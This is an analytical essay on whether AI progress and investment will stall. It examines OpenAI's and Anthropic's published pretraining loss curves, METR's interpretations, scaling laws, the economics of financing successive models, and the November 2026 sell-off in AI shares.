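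The slower line averages over uneven progress. OpenAI's loss dropped by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, about as much as the fitted line falls between late 2022 and February 2026. GPT-4o, o3 and, at the end of 2025, GPT-5.2 were almost level with GPT-4. Only GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss. Mowshowitz notes that the main series began to improve again with GPT-5.3, and that GPT-5.5 only matched GPT-4.5. So the headlines of November 2024 were right about OpenAI's pretraining, though the loss had already been nearly flat for a year and a half.

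Kaplan published Anthropic's curve on December 4, partly in response to Pachocki. Techkoll reports that METR's researchers think Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, but the change is less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026 while OpenAI's was relatively flat. The two companies use different test text, so their loss levels aren't comparable, but the shapes of the curves suggest that much of the plateau was specific to OpenAI.

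This also weakens the peak-data explanation. Anthropic and OpenAI had much the same public internet to train on. If a shortage of text had caused OpenAI's flat years, Anthropic's loss should have flattened too, unless Anthropic had found far more text elsewhere or used its text much better. Sutskever may still be right in the longer run, but the curves give little reason to think a lack of data held OpenAI back.

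### Faster loss, steady ability

The capability indexes of Epoch AI and METR show no sharp acceleration in early 2026, according to Techkoll, although OpenAI's loss alone would suggest that its models improved much faster in 2026 than in 2025. Three METR researchers suggested a reason on December 5. Models differ in how well they predict the next token and in how well they use a long series of tokens to work towards an answer. OpenAI may have made most of its progress in the second skill until 2025 and shifted to the first in 2026, so that overall capability rose fairly steadily. METR published this as a research note, which it reviews less thoroughly than its reports, and described it only as a possible explanation.

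A measurement on other models fits this idea. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* covers 19 reasoning models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, whose parameters anyone can download. It estimates that their scores on Epoch AI's index would rise by 6.9 points a year if the pretraining loss stayed the same. The best open models gained 13.3 points a year overall, so about half of the progress did not depend on a lower loss. Ivanov cautions that this may not apply to the leading companies' closed models.

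This is awkward for the argument against a winter. An investor who followed OpenAI's model loss would have seen a stall in 2025 and a boom in 2026, while one who followed the capability indexes would have seen a speed-up in 2024 and then nothing unusual. The indexes were the better guide to what customers were buying, but there was no scaling law for forecasting them.

### Explanations for the fall of 2026

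A LessWrong user offers a fairly mundane explanation in *gw's Shortform* (2026). According to gw, it was widely known that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, then described Spud, a model from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Spud's date is close to the bend in METR's graph. By then OpenAI had far more chips than its earlier runs had used, so once it had fixed its problems, it could apply the delayed ideas and scale up several times in quick succession. Outsiders usually estimate that the largest runs take three or four months, and gw infers a gap of five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2, which is long enough for another such run. This is gw's default explanation, though gw does not claim to have proved it.

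It differs from Transformer's account on the important question of whether OpenAI chose to wait, because it lacked chips or had cheaper options, or tried to train larger models and failed. Failure would mean there was a technical stall, and that the public had no warning of it from small training runs or a scaling law. Both accounts may be true, since a company can be short of chips and also have trouble with the large runs it does attempt.

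AI systems may also have begun to speed up the research. METR estimated that by October 2026 the pace of AI research at Anthropic had doubled, probably in large part because Anthropic was using AI to automate the work. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key*, reports that METR was far from certain, and that the true figure could be anywhere from a 30 per cent speed-up to a tripling. Anthropic also barred METR from publishing the company's own assessment of how much progress came from fundamental algorithmic breakthroughs, as opposed to better training methods. That assessment would have been useful here, because breakthroughs and better training methods may affect the loss quite differently.

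nostalgebraist doubts that automated research explains Anthropic's acceleration in late 2025. OpenAI's models had sped up by a similar amount, about twofold, in 2024, when AI agents were too weak to help much, and everyone credited reinforcement learning. If automated research were the cause, one might expect the industry's best models to have sped up twice, to four times the original pace. What happened looks more like a single improvement that reached the two companies at different times.

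That is a good argument about capability scores, but it can't explain OpenAI's loss curve, because OpenAI measures the loss before reinforcement learning. The evidence for automated research at OpenAI is also indirect, since METR's estimate concerns Anthropic. Lorica reports that Pachocki thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms, with AI contributing, could come as early as 2027. That burst can hardly be his main explanation for the acceleration of 2026.

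### Whether the bend is real

Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of OpenAI's graph may come from how OpenAI measured the loss. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible, and notes that OpenAI admits its test set is small. A small test set makes each figure less exact, but every model predicts the same text, so an unusual sample would affect them all similarly. A fall from about 0.90 to 0.76 would also be large for an error of this kind.

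OpenAI also changed the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the graph may not correct for the change. Suppose the old tokenizer splits a file into 1,000 tokens, which a model predicts with an average loss of 0.90, for a total of 900. If a new tokenizer uses longer tokens and needs only 950, a model that predicts the file exactly as well still has a total loss of 900, but its average rises to about 0.95. That increase is larger than the whole difference between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5.

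An uncorrected change of this kind could have hidden real progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which would make the plateau partly an artifact. It could not have produced the drop in 2026 unless OpenAI later switched to shorter tokens.

Ord also objects that the test consists entirely of code. Companies have been training their newer models on more code, so the loss on code might fall quickly while the loss on other text does not. Raschka, who takes the graph as evidence that pretraining never reached a plateau, also says companies may still find gains by adjusting the amount of code in the training mix. Ivanov tested the objection on his 19 open models by measuring their losses on code, web pages and a mixture of other text, all written after the models' training data ended. The three losses rose and fell closely together, and his results did not depend on which one he used.

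This weakens the objection but doesn't remove it. Ivanov showed that open models that predict code well tend to predict other text well too. OpenAI could still have trained more heavily on code in early 2026, and its own software is a narrow sample even of code. Publishing the same 13 losses on ordinary English would settle most of the question.

### Loss by date and loss by compute

Even if the bend is real, it neither confirms nor refutes a scaling law. OpenAI, Anthropic and METR all plot loss against date, while the laws relate loss to compute. The table follows an invented company whose losses obey one unchanging law,

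$$L = 0.60 + 0.30\,C^{-0.15}$$

where $C$ is its training compute as a multiple of the first year's.

| Year | Compute | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 0.89 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 15 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 30 | 0.78 |

On a graph of loss against date, this company's progress seems to stall for two years and then speed up eightfold. The law hasn't changed, and anyone who knew the company's compute could have predicted every figure. The losses would be the same if the company's compute had stayed at 1 but better methods had made it 1.2, 1.5, 15 and 30 times as effective in years 2 to 5. The old law would then have predicted none of the fall in loss.

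Outsiders cannot tell which of these is closer to what happened at OpenAI. Raschka would still like to see the same graph with compute on the horizontal axis, but OpenAI has not published one. Anthropic has given a partial answer for its own models. Their loss kept falling even though most of those released in 2026 took fewer than $10^{26}$ operations to train, which suggests that better methods accounted for much of the improvement.

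A graph by date therefore can't show whether stalls are foreseeable. OpenAI may have known in 2023 exactly what loss each of its models would reach, because it knew how much compute it planned to use. If so, only OpenAI could have predicted the flat years. Investors would have needed the company's training plans as well as its scaling curve.

### Two reports from Stanford

Two expert reviews of 2026, both from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, seem to disagree about whether progress was slowing. The AI Index, an annual collection of statistics published in April, described rapid gains. Lynch cites Terminal-Bench, a test of real-world computer tasks, where the success rate of AI agents rose from 20 per cent in 2025 to 77.3 per cent. On cybersecurity problems, it rose from 15 per cent in 2024 to 93 per cent. But models still had trouble telling the time, and robots completed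 only 12 per cent of household tasks.

The AI100 study, which appears every five years, came out on November 10. Its 12-person panel found that scaling had driven the main advances since 2021 but was running into limits, because new, high-quality data was becoming scarce and the compute for the best models cost too much (Constantin, 2026, *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road*). The panel expected the next phase to depend on better algorithms, smaller models and giving models more time to reason.

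The AI Index and the AI100 panel can be reconciled because the Index measured what models could do, while the panel was judging one way of making them better. Models can keep improving when one method stops yielding gains, as they did in 2025.

The panel's forecast looked doubtful within two weeks, at least for pretraining. On November 20, as Kahn recounts, news broke that a mathematician at Anthropic had used an unreleased model to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which many people consider the greatest unsolved problem in mathematics. Two days later, OpenAI's figures showed the fastest fall in pretraining loss since the series began, except perhaps for the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. But the panel's emphasis on better algorithms agrees well with what Kaplan disclosed in December. The panel had warned that its report would "be out of date by the time you read it", and it could not have used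 either company's loss curve, since neither was public.

*AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026) reports that few people had predicted even five years earlier where AI would be in 2026, and that the panel expected the next five years to be just as surprising if the pace continued. Most of the surprises so far have been good for investors, but if experts could not foresee those, there is little reason to trust them to foresee a bad one, such as another AI winter.

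### Who was right, and why

Altman's "there is no wall" was a good forecast of what models would be able to do, but it was misleading about OpenAI's pretraining, because the company's main models had barely improved on GPT-4's loss in 20 months. Altman had access to these figures, unlike his readers. The people who leaked the disappointment over Orion were right about pretraining, but the headline writers were wrong to infer that AI progress as a whole was ending.

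The most accurate forecast was that pretraining had paused and would resume. McGrew, Pandey and You based it on evidence that outsiders could partly check, such as how many chips OpenAI had, how long data centres take to build and how cheap the alternatives were. OpenAI's loss started falling again in early 2026, roughly when much more compute became available. But the forecast was imprecise, because none of them said how fast the loss would fall. You's date for a run of $10^{27}$ operations also remains hard to check while companies keep their compute secret.

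Scaling laws supplied only the assumption that more compute would keep helping, without which nobody could have expected larger runs to produce better models. The timing depended on the supply of chips, and the improvement in between came from reinforcement learning, for which no public scaling law existed when companies began to rely on it.

The next year should help show which explanation for the 2026 acceleration is right, because they predict different things. On METR's faster line, the figure would drop from 0.76 in November 2026 to Pachocki's next range of 0.70 to 0.68 between April and June 2027, while on the older, slower line it would take until 2029 or 2030. The decline should slow before reaching that range if OpenAI was mainly working through a backlog of delayed research, but continue at the same pace or speed up if AI systems are now doing a growing share of the research.

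## Does predictable progress keep investment flowing?

The last two premises of the argument against a winter are that investors can work out roughly what the next model will be worth (premise 4) and that they do not panic because they know their odds (premise 5). Neither premise has held up well in 2026. A scaling law helps to predict what an improvement will cost, but investors also need to know what customers will pay for it. In November 2026, shares in AI companies fell sharply while the models were improving quickly.

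### When each model pays for the next

Investment in AI can sustain itself if the earnings from each model cover the cost of the next one. Suppose a company spends $1 billion on a model that earns $3 billion, after running costs, before a better one replaces it. Each further step in ability takes ten times as much compute as the last. Earnings grow by a factor $v$ from one model to the next, and over the same time, better chips and methods make a given amount of compute $g$ times cheaper. The cost of a model then grows by a factor of $10/g$, so earnings keep up with costs only if

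$$v \times g \ge 10$$

The table assumes that earnings triple with each model, and compares three values of $g$. All figures are in billions of dollars.

| Model | Earnings | Cost if compute gets no cheaper | Cost if it gets 2 times cheaper | Cost if it gets 4 times cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Second | 9 | 10 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Third | 27 | 100 | 25 | 6.3 |
| Fourth | 81 | 1,000 | 125 | 15.6 |

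If compute gets no cheaper, the company already loses money on its second model. If it gets four times cheaper, each model earns enough to pay for the next, with money left over. The middle case is the most misleading, because the first three models all earn more than they cost and the fourth makes a large loss. The company would also need outside money from the start, since the $3 billion its first model earns doesn't cover the $5 billion its second costs.

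The scaling law gives only the tenfold increase in compute for each step, and efficiency gains could offset much of that increase. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that efficiency improves sixfold a year. At that rate, compute becomes ten times as effective in about 15 months, so a company that took one step every 15 months would pay roughly the same each time. But other estimates range from almost no gain to 300-fold a year.

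Better methods also spread to competitors, who then cut their prices, so the improvements that make the next model affordable also reduce what a company can earn from the last one. The European Central Bank (ECB) has warned of a similar risk, that competition from cheaper AI models could undermine the share prices of AI companies, according to The Brussels Times' *Eurozone faces dual threat of sovereign debt shifts and AI market turmoil* (2026).

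Nobody has a comparable law for $v$, the growth in earnings, since Altman gave no measurements to support his claim about the value of intelligence. Even a company that knows its scaling curve, compute and prices can misjudge its earnings. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026) reports that OpenAI ended November 2026 with revenue of about $50 billion a year. That was roughly unchanged from two months earlier and nearly 20 per cent below the company's internal target for the quarter, after a muted response to its latest model, GPT-6.2.

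OpenAI's pretraining loss was falling quickly at the time, so the technical side of its plan was going very well. Two months at one company is a small sample, and some of the missing customers may have gone to Anthropic. Still, OpenAI was probably better placed than any outside investor to predict what its next model would earn, and its forecast for just one quarter ahead was far off.

### Moore's law

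The computer chip industry is the best precedent for the argument. Under Moore's law, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years for decades. Chipmakers, their equipment suppliers and software companies all planned around the next doubling, so each could invest expecting the others to be ready.

Chipmakers kept investing even though the returns to research were diminishing. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues calculated in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that doubling chip density now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Diminishing returns therefore don't have to end a boom if progress is regular and customers want the product.

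However, the cost rose much less with each step than it does for AI companies. An 18-fold increase over roughly 20 doublings means that each doubling took about 15 per cent more research than the one before. A further step along a scaling curve, with the same methods and chips, costs ten times as much as the last. Chip buyers also had a good idea of what a doubling was worth, because for most of that period a new chip ran their existing programs faster or did the same work for less money. A lower pretraining loss does not give buyers such a simple benefit.

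Moore's law did not prevent slumps in the chip industry. Worldwide chip sales fell by about a third in 2001, even though transistor counts kept doubling, and recovered within a few years. This fits the weaker claim that any AI downturn will be short better than the stronger claim that there will be none.

### The telecom boom

Telecommunications companies also had a growing market, but many still failed. Between 1996 and 2001 they borrowed heavily to lay fibre-optic cable for the internet. *The AI crash is what the revolution needs* (Croucher, 2026) cites a Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond study that traced how the industry's capital spending soared and many companies then went bankrupt.

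The mathematician Andrew Odlyzko found that internet traffic roughly doubled every year from 1997, including the years after the crash. Funding collapsed even though the growth that investors had paid for continued.

One reason is that many investors believed traffic was growing much faster than it was. People in the industry kept repeating that it doubled every 100 days, which had been about right for a short time in 1995 and 1996. Doubling every year multiplies traffic by 16 in four years, whereas doubling every 100 days multiplies it by about 25,000. Odlyzko and a colleague published their lower figure in 1998, during the boom, but this good measurement didn't stop companies from building for the traffic they had been promised.

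Even the right traffic curve would not have let telecom investors forecast revenue. Engineers learned to send many wavelengths of light through a single fibre, which multiplied the capacity of cables already in the ground, and competition drove prices down. Traffic was roughly comparable to the loss in AI, since both change quite regularly but neither is what customers pay for.

Croucher notes that demand eventually caught up with the networks, though many of the companies that built them did not survive. AI data centres may leave less of lasting use, because fibre stays useful for decades while AI chips quickly lose much of their value as newer ones come out. The buildings and power connections should last longer than the chips.

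The AI boom is also larger relative to the economy than the railway and internet booms were. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI*, puts peak investment at 1.1 per cent of US economic output for the internet and telecom boom, 2.2 per cent for the railways and 3.6 per cent for AI.

### From profits to borrowed money

For the first few years of the boom, the large cloud companies paid for AI mostly from their own profits. Their managers and shareholders had to believe in scaling, but hardly any lenders needed to. In January 2026, *Financing the AI boom*, a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, predicted that the size of the investment would force companies to borrow. According to the bulletin, the risks to the economy were moderate, but the boom could last only if AI companies met high expectations for their earnings.

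The shift came quickly. Free cash flow is the money a company takes in from its business minus its capital spending, and Croucher reports that the ECB found it had turned negative in 2026 for most of the large US cloud companies. Several other forecasts point the same way:

- The bank Morgan Stanley expected these companies to take in about $1 trillion from their businesses in 2027 and to spend more than $1.2 trillion on capital projects, according to 董 (2026), in *AI“资本局”*, a Chinese news report.
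- S&P Global Ratings expected six large companies to have negative free cash flow in both 2026 and 2027, with a recovery only by 2029, as 界面新闻's *标普：超大规模云服务商AI基础设施投资2027年将超1.3万亿美元* (2026) reported in August.
- After the companies published their results in the autumn, analysts raised their forecasts of capital spending at the five largest by $189 billion over three financial years, but their forecasts of operating cash flow by only $102 billion. These figures come from S&P Global Market Intelligence, by way of 金融界's *5.8万亿美元砸向AI！五大云厂商资本开支将耗尽经营现金流，2028年净债务预测翻倍* (2026).

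Google, for example, used to spend more than $60 billion a year buying back its own shares. According to Morgan Stanley's report, it stopped the buybacks and sold $50 billion of new shares in the second quarter of 2026, which freed more than $110 billion for AI.

Much of the borrowing doesn't appear in the companies' accounts as debt. A cloud company signs a lease for a data centre that somebody else will build, and the builder borrows against the promised rent. Under American accounting rules, the cloud company doesn't record the lease until the data centre goes into use. *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the ECB counted more than $4 trillion of such off-balance-sheet commitments at eight technology companies in mid-2026, more than the total liabilities on their balance sheets. The US Federal Reserve,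 using a different method and list of companies, counted more than $3 trillion.

The ECB also worries about circular financing. Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in an AI company, which spends it all on the chipmaker's chips. The chipmaker reports $10 billion in sales, although no outside customer has paid for anything. The AI company may well find customers later, but until it does, those sales are weak evidence of demand. Boris Vujčić, the ECB's vice-president, warns in the foreword to its *Financial Stability Review* (2026) that such deals make it difficult to tell how much real demand there is. This is a serious problem for premise 4, because investors have to start from what people paid for earlier models when they value the next one.

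Borrowing also makes investment depend on the confidence of outside lenders. An AI company's staff can see its loss curve and its training plans. A pension fund that bought a data-centre bond could see neither until late 2026. It can now see the loss curve but not the plans, so even a very accurate scaling law gives it little reassurance.

When companies borrow to buy chips, interest rates matter as much as the technology. A company that borrows $10 billion and repays it in equal annual instalments over six years pays $1.97 billion a year at 5 per cent interest and $2.16 billion at 8 per cent. At the higher rate, the chips have to earn about 10 per cent more to break even, even though the scaling curve is the same.

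Interest rates rose in the late summer of 2026, and lenders became cautious well before shares crashed. Parekh reports that new borrowing for AI worldwide fell from $113 billion in June to $23 billion in September. *Investors Turn on Data Center Builders* (Weber, Sriram and Renbarger, 2026) describes how, by mid-October, rising rates were hurting neoclouds, the smaller companies that borrow to build data centres and rent out computing power. It also cites data from the payments company Ramp in which businesses' spending on AI tokens was levelling out.

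The economist Torsten Slok is less worried about the lenders. In a paper for an ECB forum, he points out that pension funds, insurers and sovereign wealth funds provide much more of the money than in past booms (Slok, 2026). They can't lose their funding overnight as a bank can when depositors leave, and research has found that insurers tend to steady markets in a downturn. In his example, a pension fund with payments to make over 20 years is a good match for a data centre that lasts 20 years.

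This is a good argument against a sudden run on existing loans. It is less persuasive about new loans, because a patient lender can hold its old bonds and still refuse to buy more. The chips in a data centre also age much faster than the building, and Lichtenberg notes that one of the ECB's concerns is loans that outlast the assets they paid for.

### The sell-off of November 2026

The Nasdaq Composite, a share index dominated by technology companies, reached a record on October 6, 2026. The table shows what happened next. The record and the low are approximate because they are calculated from percentages in the news reports.

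| Date | Nasdaq Composite | Below the record |
|---|---|---|
| October 6 | about 27,600 | |
| November 5 | 24,315 | 11.9% |
| Low, around November 20 | about 22,600 | about 18% |
| November 30 | 24,479 | 11.3% |
| December 1 | 24,800 | 10.1% |
| December 4 | 24,187 | 12.4% |

The first big fall followed the US midterm elections of November 3. *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that voters overwhelmingly backed candidates and ballot measures that sought to limit the building of AI data centres. On November 5 the index fell 5.5 per cent. *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the chipmaker Nvidia fell 9.3 per cent and its rival AMD 17.3 per cent.

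Early the next week, much of the loss seemed to be over. The neocloud CoreWeave rose 24.7 per cent in one day (Choe, 2026, *AI stocks rebound as Wall Street rallies, Nasdaq gains 1.6%*). Then shares fell again, and the Nasdaq dropped 10 per cent in the week to November 20. Croucher calls this its steepest weekly fall since 2020 and puts the loss in market value at more than $4 trillion.

The Nasdaq recovered nearly as fast, gaining 8.23 per cent over six trading days, according to The Bull's *Nasdaq Composite Finds Some Relief Into December* (2026). It rose further on December 1. On December 4, after the news about OpenAI's revenue, the index fell 2.37 per cent and Nvidia fell 7.81 per cent. This left the Nasdaq within 1 per cent of its November 5 close.

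### What investors were reacting to

None of the explanations offered for the November falls involves a failed scaling law. The most direct explanation is political. Analysts at the bank UBS thought pauses in construction could put at risk about 30 per cent of the data-centre capacity the United States expected to add in 2028, according to Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026). Dan Ives, an analyst usually optimistic about technology shares, estimated that at least 10 per cent of the 800 to 1,000 planned AI data centres would never be built.

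A scaling law can help estimate how much this would affect the models. With the published Chinchilla constants, a training run with 30 per cent less compute ends with only 5 to 6 per cent more removable loss. The effect on a typical run would probably be smaller, since UBS's figure covers only the additions planned for one year. But a company that sells chips for those data centres would lose 30 per cent of the sales it expected from them. This may be why chipmakers' shares fell so much further than those of the companies that use their chips. On November 5, when AMD lost more than a sixth of its value, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Alphabet each lost between 2 and 4 per cent.

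The calculation also shows how a scaling law can hurt the people who finance compute. Loss falls so slowly as compute grows that an AI company can use much less compute without making its models much worse. If money became tight, managers who understood this would have a reason to order less compute.

Another explanation is higher interest rates, which Reuters reports had already limited smaller companies' ability to borrow. The cost of insuring CoreWeave's debt against default reached a record on November 5. Anthropic's flotation on November 19, the largest ever, then tested how much investors would pay for an AI company when they could earn nearly 5 per cent on a ten-year US government bond.

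Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November during a personal scandal, and the company's shares fell by 23 per cent in the week to November 20, even though it had just reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, more than double that of a year earlier. The board reinstated Huang on November 23. Croucher doubts that one company's crisis can explain such a broad fall, but Nvidia had also been lending to its customers and investing in them, so they shared some of its problems.

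Meanwhile the models kept improving. News of the proof of the Riemann hypothesis broke on November 20, the last day of the Nasdaq's worst week in six years. Two days later OpenAI published its steepest fall in pretraining loss in years. Share prices fell even though this was one of the best weeks of the boom for technical progress.

Premise 5 therefore failed as stated, since some investors did panic. Even Ives, who advised against selling, called it a "panic driven sell-off". A defender of the premise could reply that these investors had never known their odds, because nobody had shown them a curve that included elections, interest rates and a chief executive's private life. That is true, but real investors will always face such risks, so premise 5 would then never apply to them.

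### A correction in how AI is financed

Croucher takes an optimistic view of the fall. He sees it as a judgment on how companies finance AI, and thinks the technology can thrive even if many of its backers falter. In his view, tighter money could push companies to wait until they know there is demand before buying chips, and to concentrate on products that pay for themselves.

The investor David Cahn draws the same distinction more sharply in *Hope Amidst the AI Carnage* (2026). He writes that investors have confused AI with the boom in capital spending. He says they now realise that the spending was unsustainable, especially since so much of it was circular, and that those who bought last are the most frightened. But he thinks the technology has never been stronger. He invests in young companies and says he sees evidence of progress six months to a year before the market does. His recent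 examples include AI systems that design chips and other hardware.

Cahn has a financial interest in this view. Young AI companies mostly buy computing power rather than sell it, so a glut of data centres would make their main supply cheaper. Others also can't easily check his claim that he sees the evidence first. But the proofs and loss curves from November support his description of the technology.

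Some financial evidence also points to a mere correction. Nvidia's sales had doubled in a year, and Croucher notes that even the ECB accepts that the cloud companies' earnings have broadly kept pace with expectations. But circular deals inflate both the sales and the earnings, which makes these figures less reassuring. Lichtenberg reports that some of Alphabet's and Amazon's income comes from marking up their stakes in Anthropic.

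### The start of an unravelling

Gary Marcus (2026) thinks the problem is deeper. In *The great Generative AI unraveling*, published on November 13, he again argues that companies with such similar methods end up in a price war, and adds that profits are still out of reach three years after he first warned of this. He cites a report that Anthropic's Claude 5.5 models cost $10 billion to develop. He allows that the models may be getting more reliable, but doubts they are improving fast enough to justify the trillions invested.

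Three days later, Marcus (2026) wrote in *Game over, man* that the bubble seemed to have popped. His new reason was that Nvidia had been financing the boom and its interim chief executive would probably lend less. Huang's return a week later undercut part of this argument. But Croucher reports that Nvidia now promises to be "disciplined and selective" about supporting its customers, so Marcus may have been right that easy credit was ending.

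His economic argument is that competition keeps earnings growth ($v$ in the worked example) too low, even if the scaling law holds and the models keep improving. The falling prices that Altman presents as good news fit this view, as do OpenAI's flat revenue and the AI100 panel's verdict that AI does not yet cover its costs.

Marcus and the optimists disagree largely about whether OpenAI and Anthropic can pay their bills. Alphabet, Microsoft, Oracle and Amazon have signed contracts with customers for $2.5 trillion of future work. According to S&P Global Market Intelligence, OpenAI and Anthropic account for 40 per cent of that, or about $998 billion. Both are losing money, and OpenAI's current revenue is about $50 billion a year. The contracts run for years, and both companies expect to grow quickly, but if they could not pay, the cloud companies would be left with the debts and would need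 other customers for their data centres.

So far the evidence favours a correction, because earnings and spending have not collapsed. This evidence is weaker than the optimists suggest, since the contracts have not yet been seriously tested. A few more quarters of flat revenue at OpenAI would make Marcus's reading much more plausible, even if every new model met its technical forecast.

### Share prices, spending plans and a winter

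An AI winter lasts for years, so a few weeks of falling share prices do not amount to one. On December 4 the Nasdaq was only about an eighth below its record.

A fall in a company's share price makes it harder to raise money by selling new shares or borrowing, though it doesn't take money from the company directly, because investors mostly buy shares from each other. If the price has fallen by a third, the company has to issue 50% more shares to raise the same sum. AP's *Nvidia, other AI stocks rise and help Wall Street recover* (2026) reports that Nvidia's shares were down by roughly that much on December 1. A fall like this would hardly have affected the cloud companies' plans when they paid for everything from profits, but it matters more now that they depend on outside money. OpenAI may be affected soon, because it is preparing for a possible stock market listing in 2027, according to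 The Brussels Times' *Wall Street ends in the red as tech stocks stumble* (2026).

Spending plans have so far gone up. S&P Global Market Intelligence reported on December 2 that analysts expected the five largest cloud companies to spend $5.8 trillion between 2026 and 2030, up from $5.3 trillion in its August estimate. Ives still expected spending of more than $1 trillion in 2027, but after the elections he predicted growth would peak that year instead of in 2028 or 2029.

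These forecasts are poor evidence that investors remain confident, because much of the spending is already committed. Morgan Stanley counted $1.1 trillion in leases that the cloud companies and Nvidia had signed but that had not yet begun. A company that lost faith in AI would still be paying for data centres it ordered last year. Analysts' long-range forecasts can also change within a quarter, as the jump from $5.3 trillion to $5.8 trillion shows.

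Spending could also level off without falling. This would not be a winter by the usual definition, since research would still have record amounts of money. But training compute could then grow only as fast as computing power became cheaper. Customers and investors might see a slowdown that the scaling law had predicted, and some would probably spend less in response.

In the telecom boom, technology shares peaked in March 2000, but telecom companies kept spending heavily for most of that year and made their deepest cuts in 2001 and 2002. If AI companies followed a similar timetable, the first clear evidence of a loss of funding would appear in their spending figures for late 2027.
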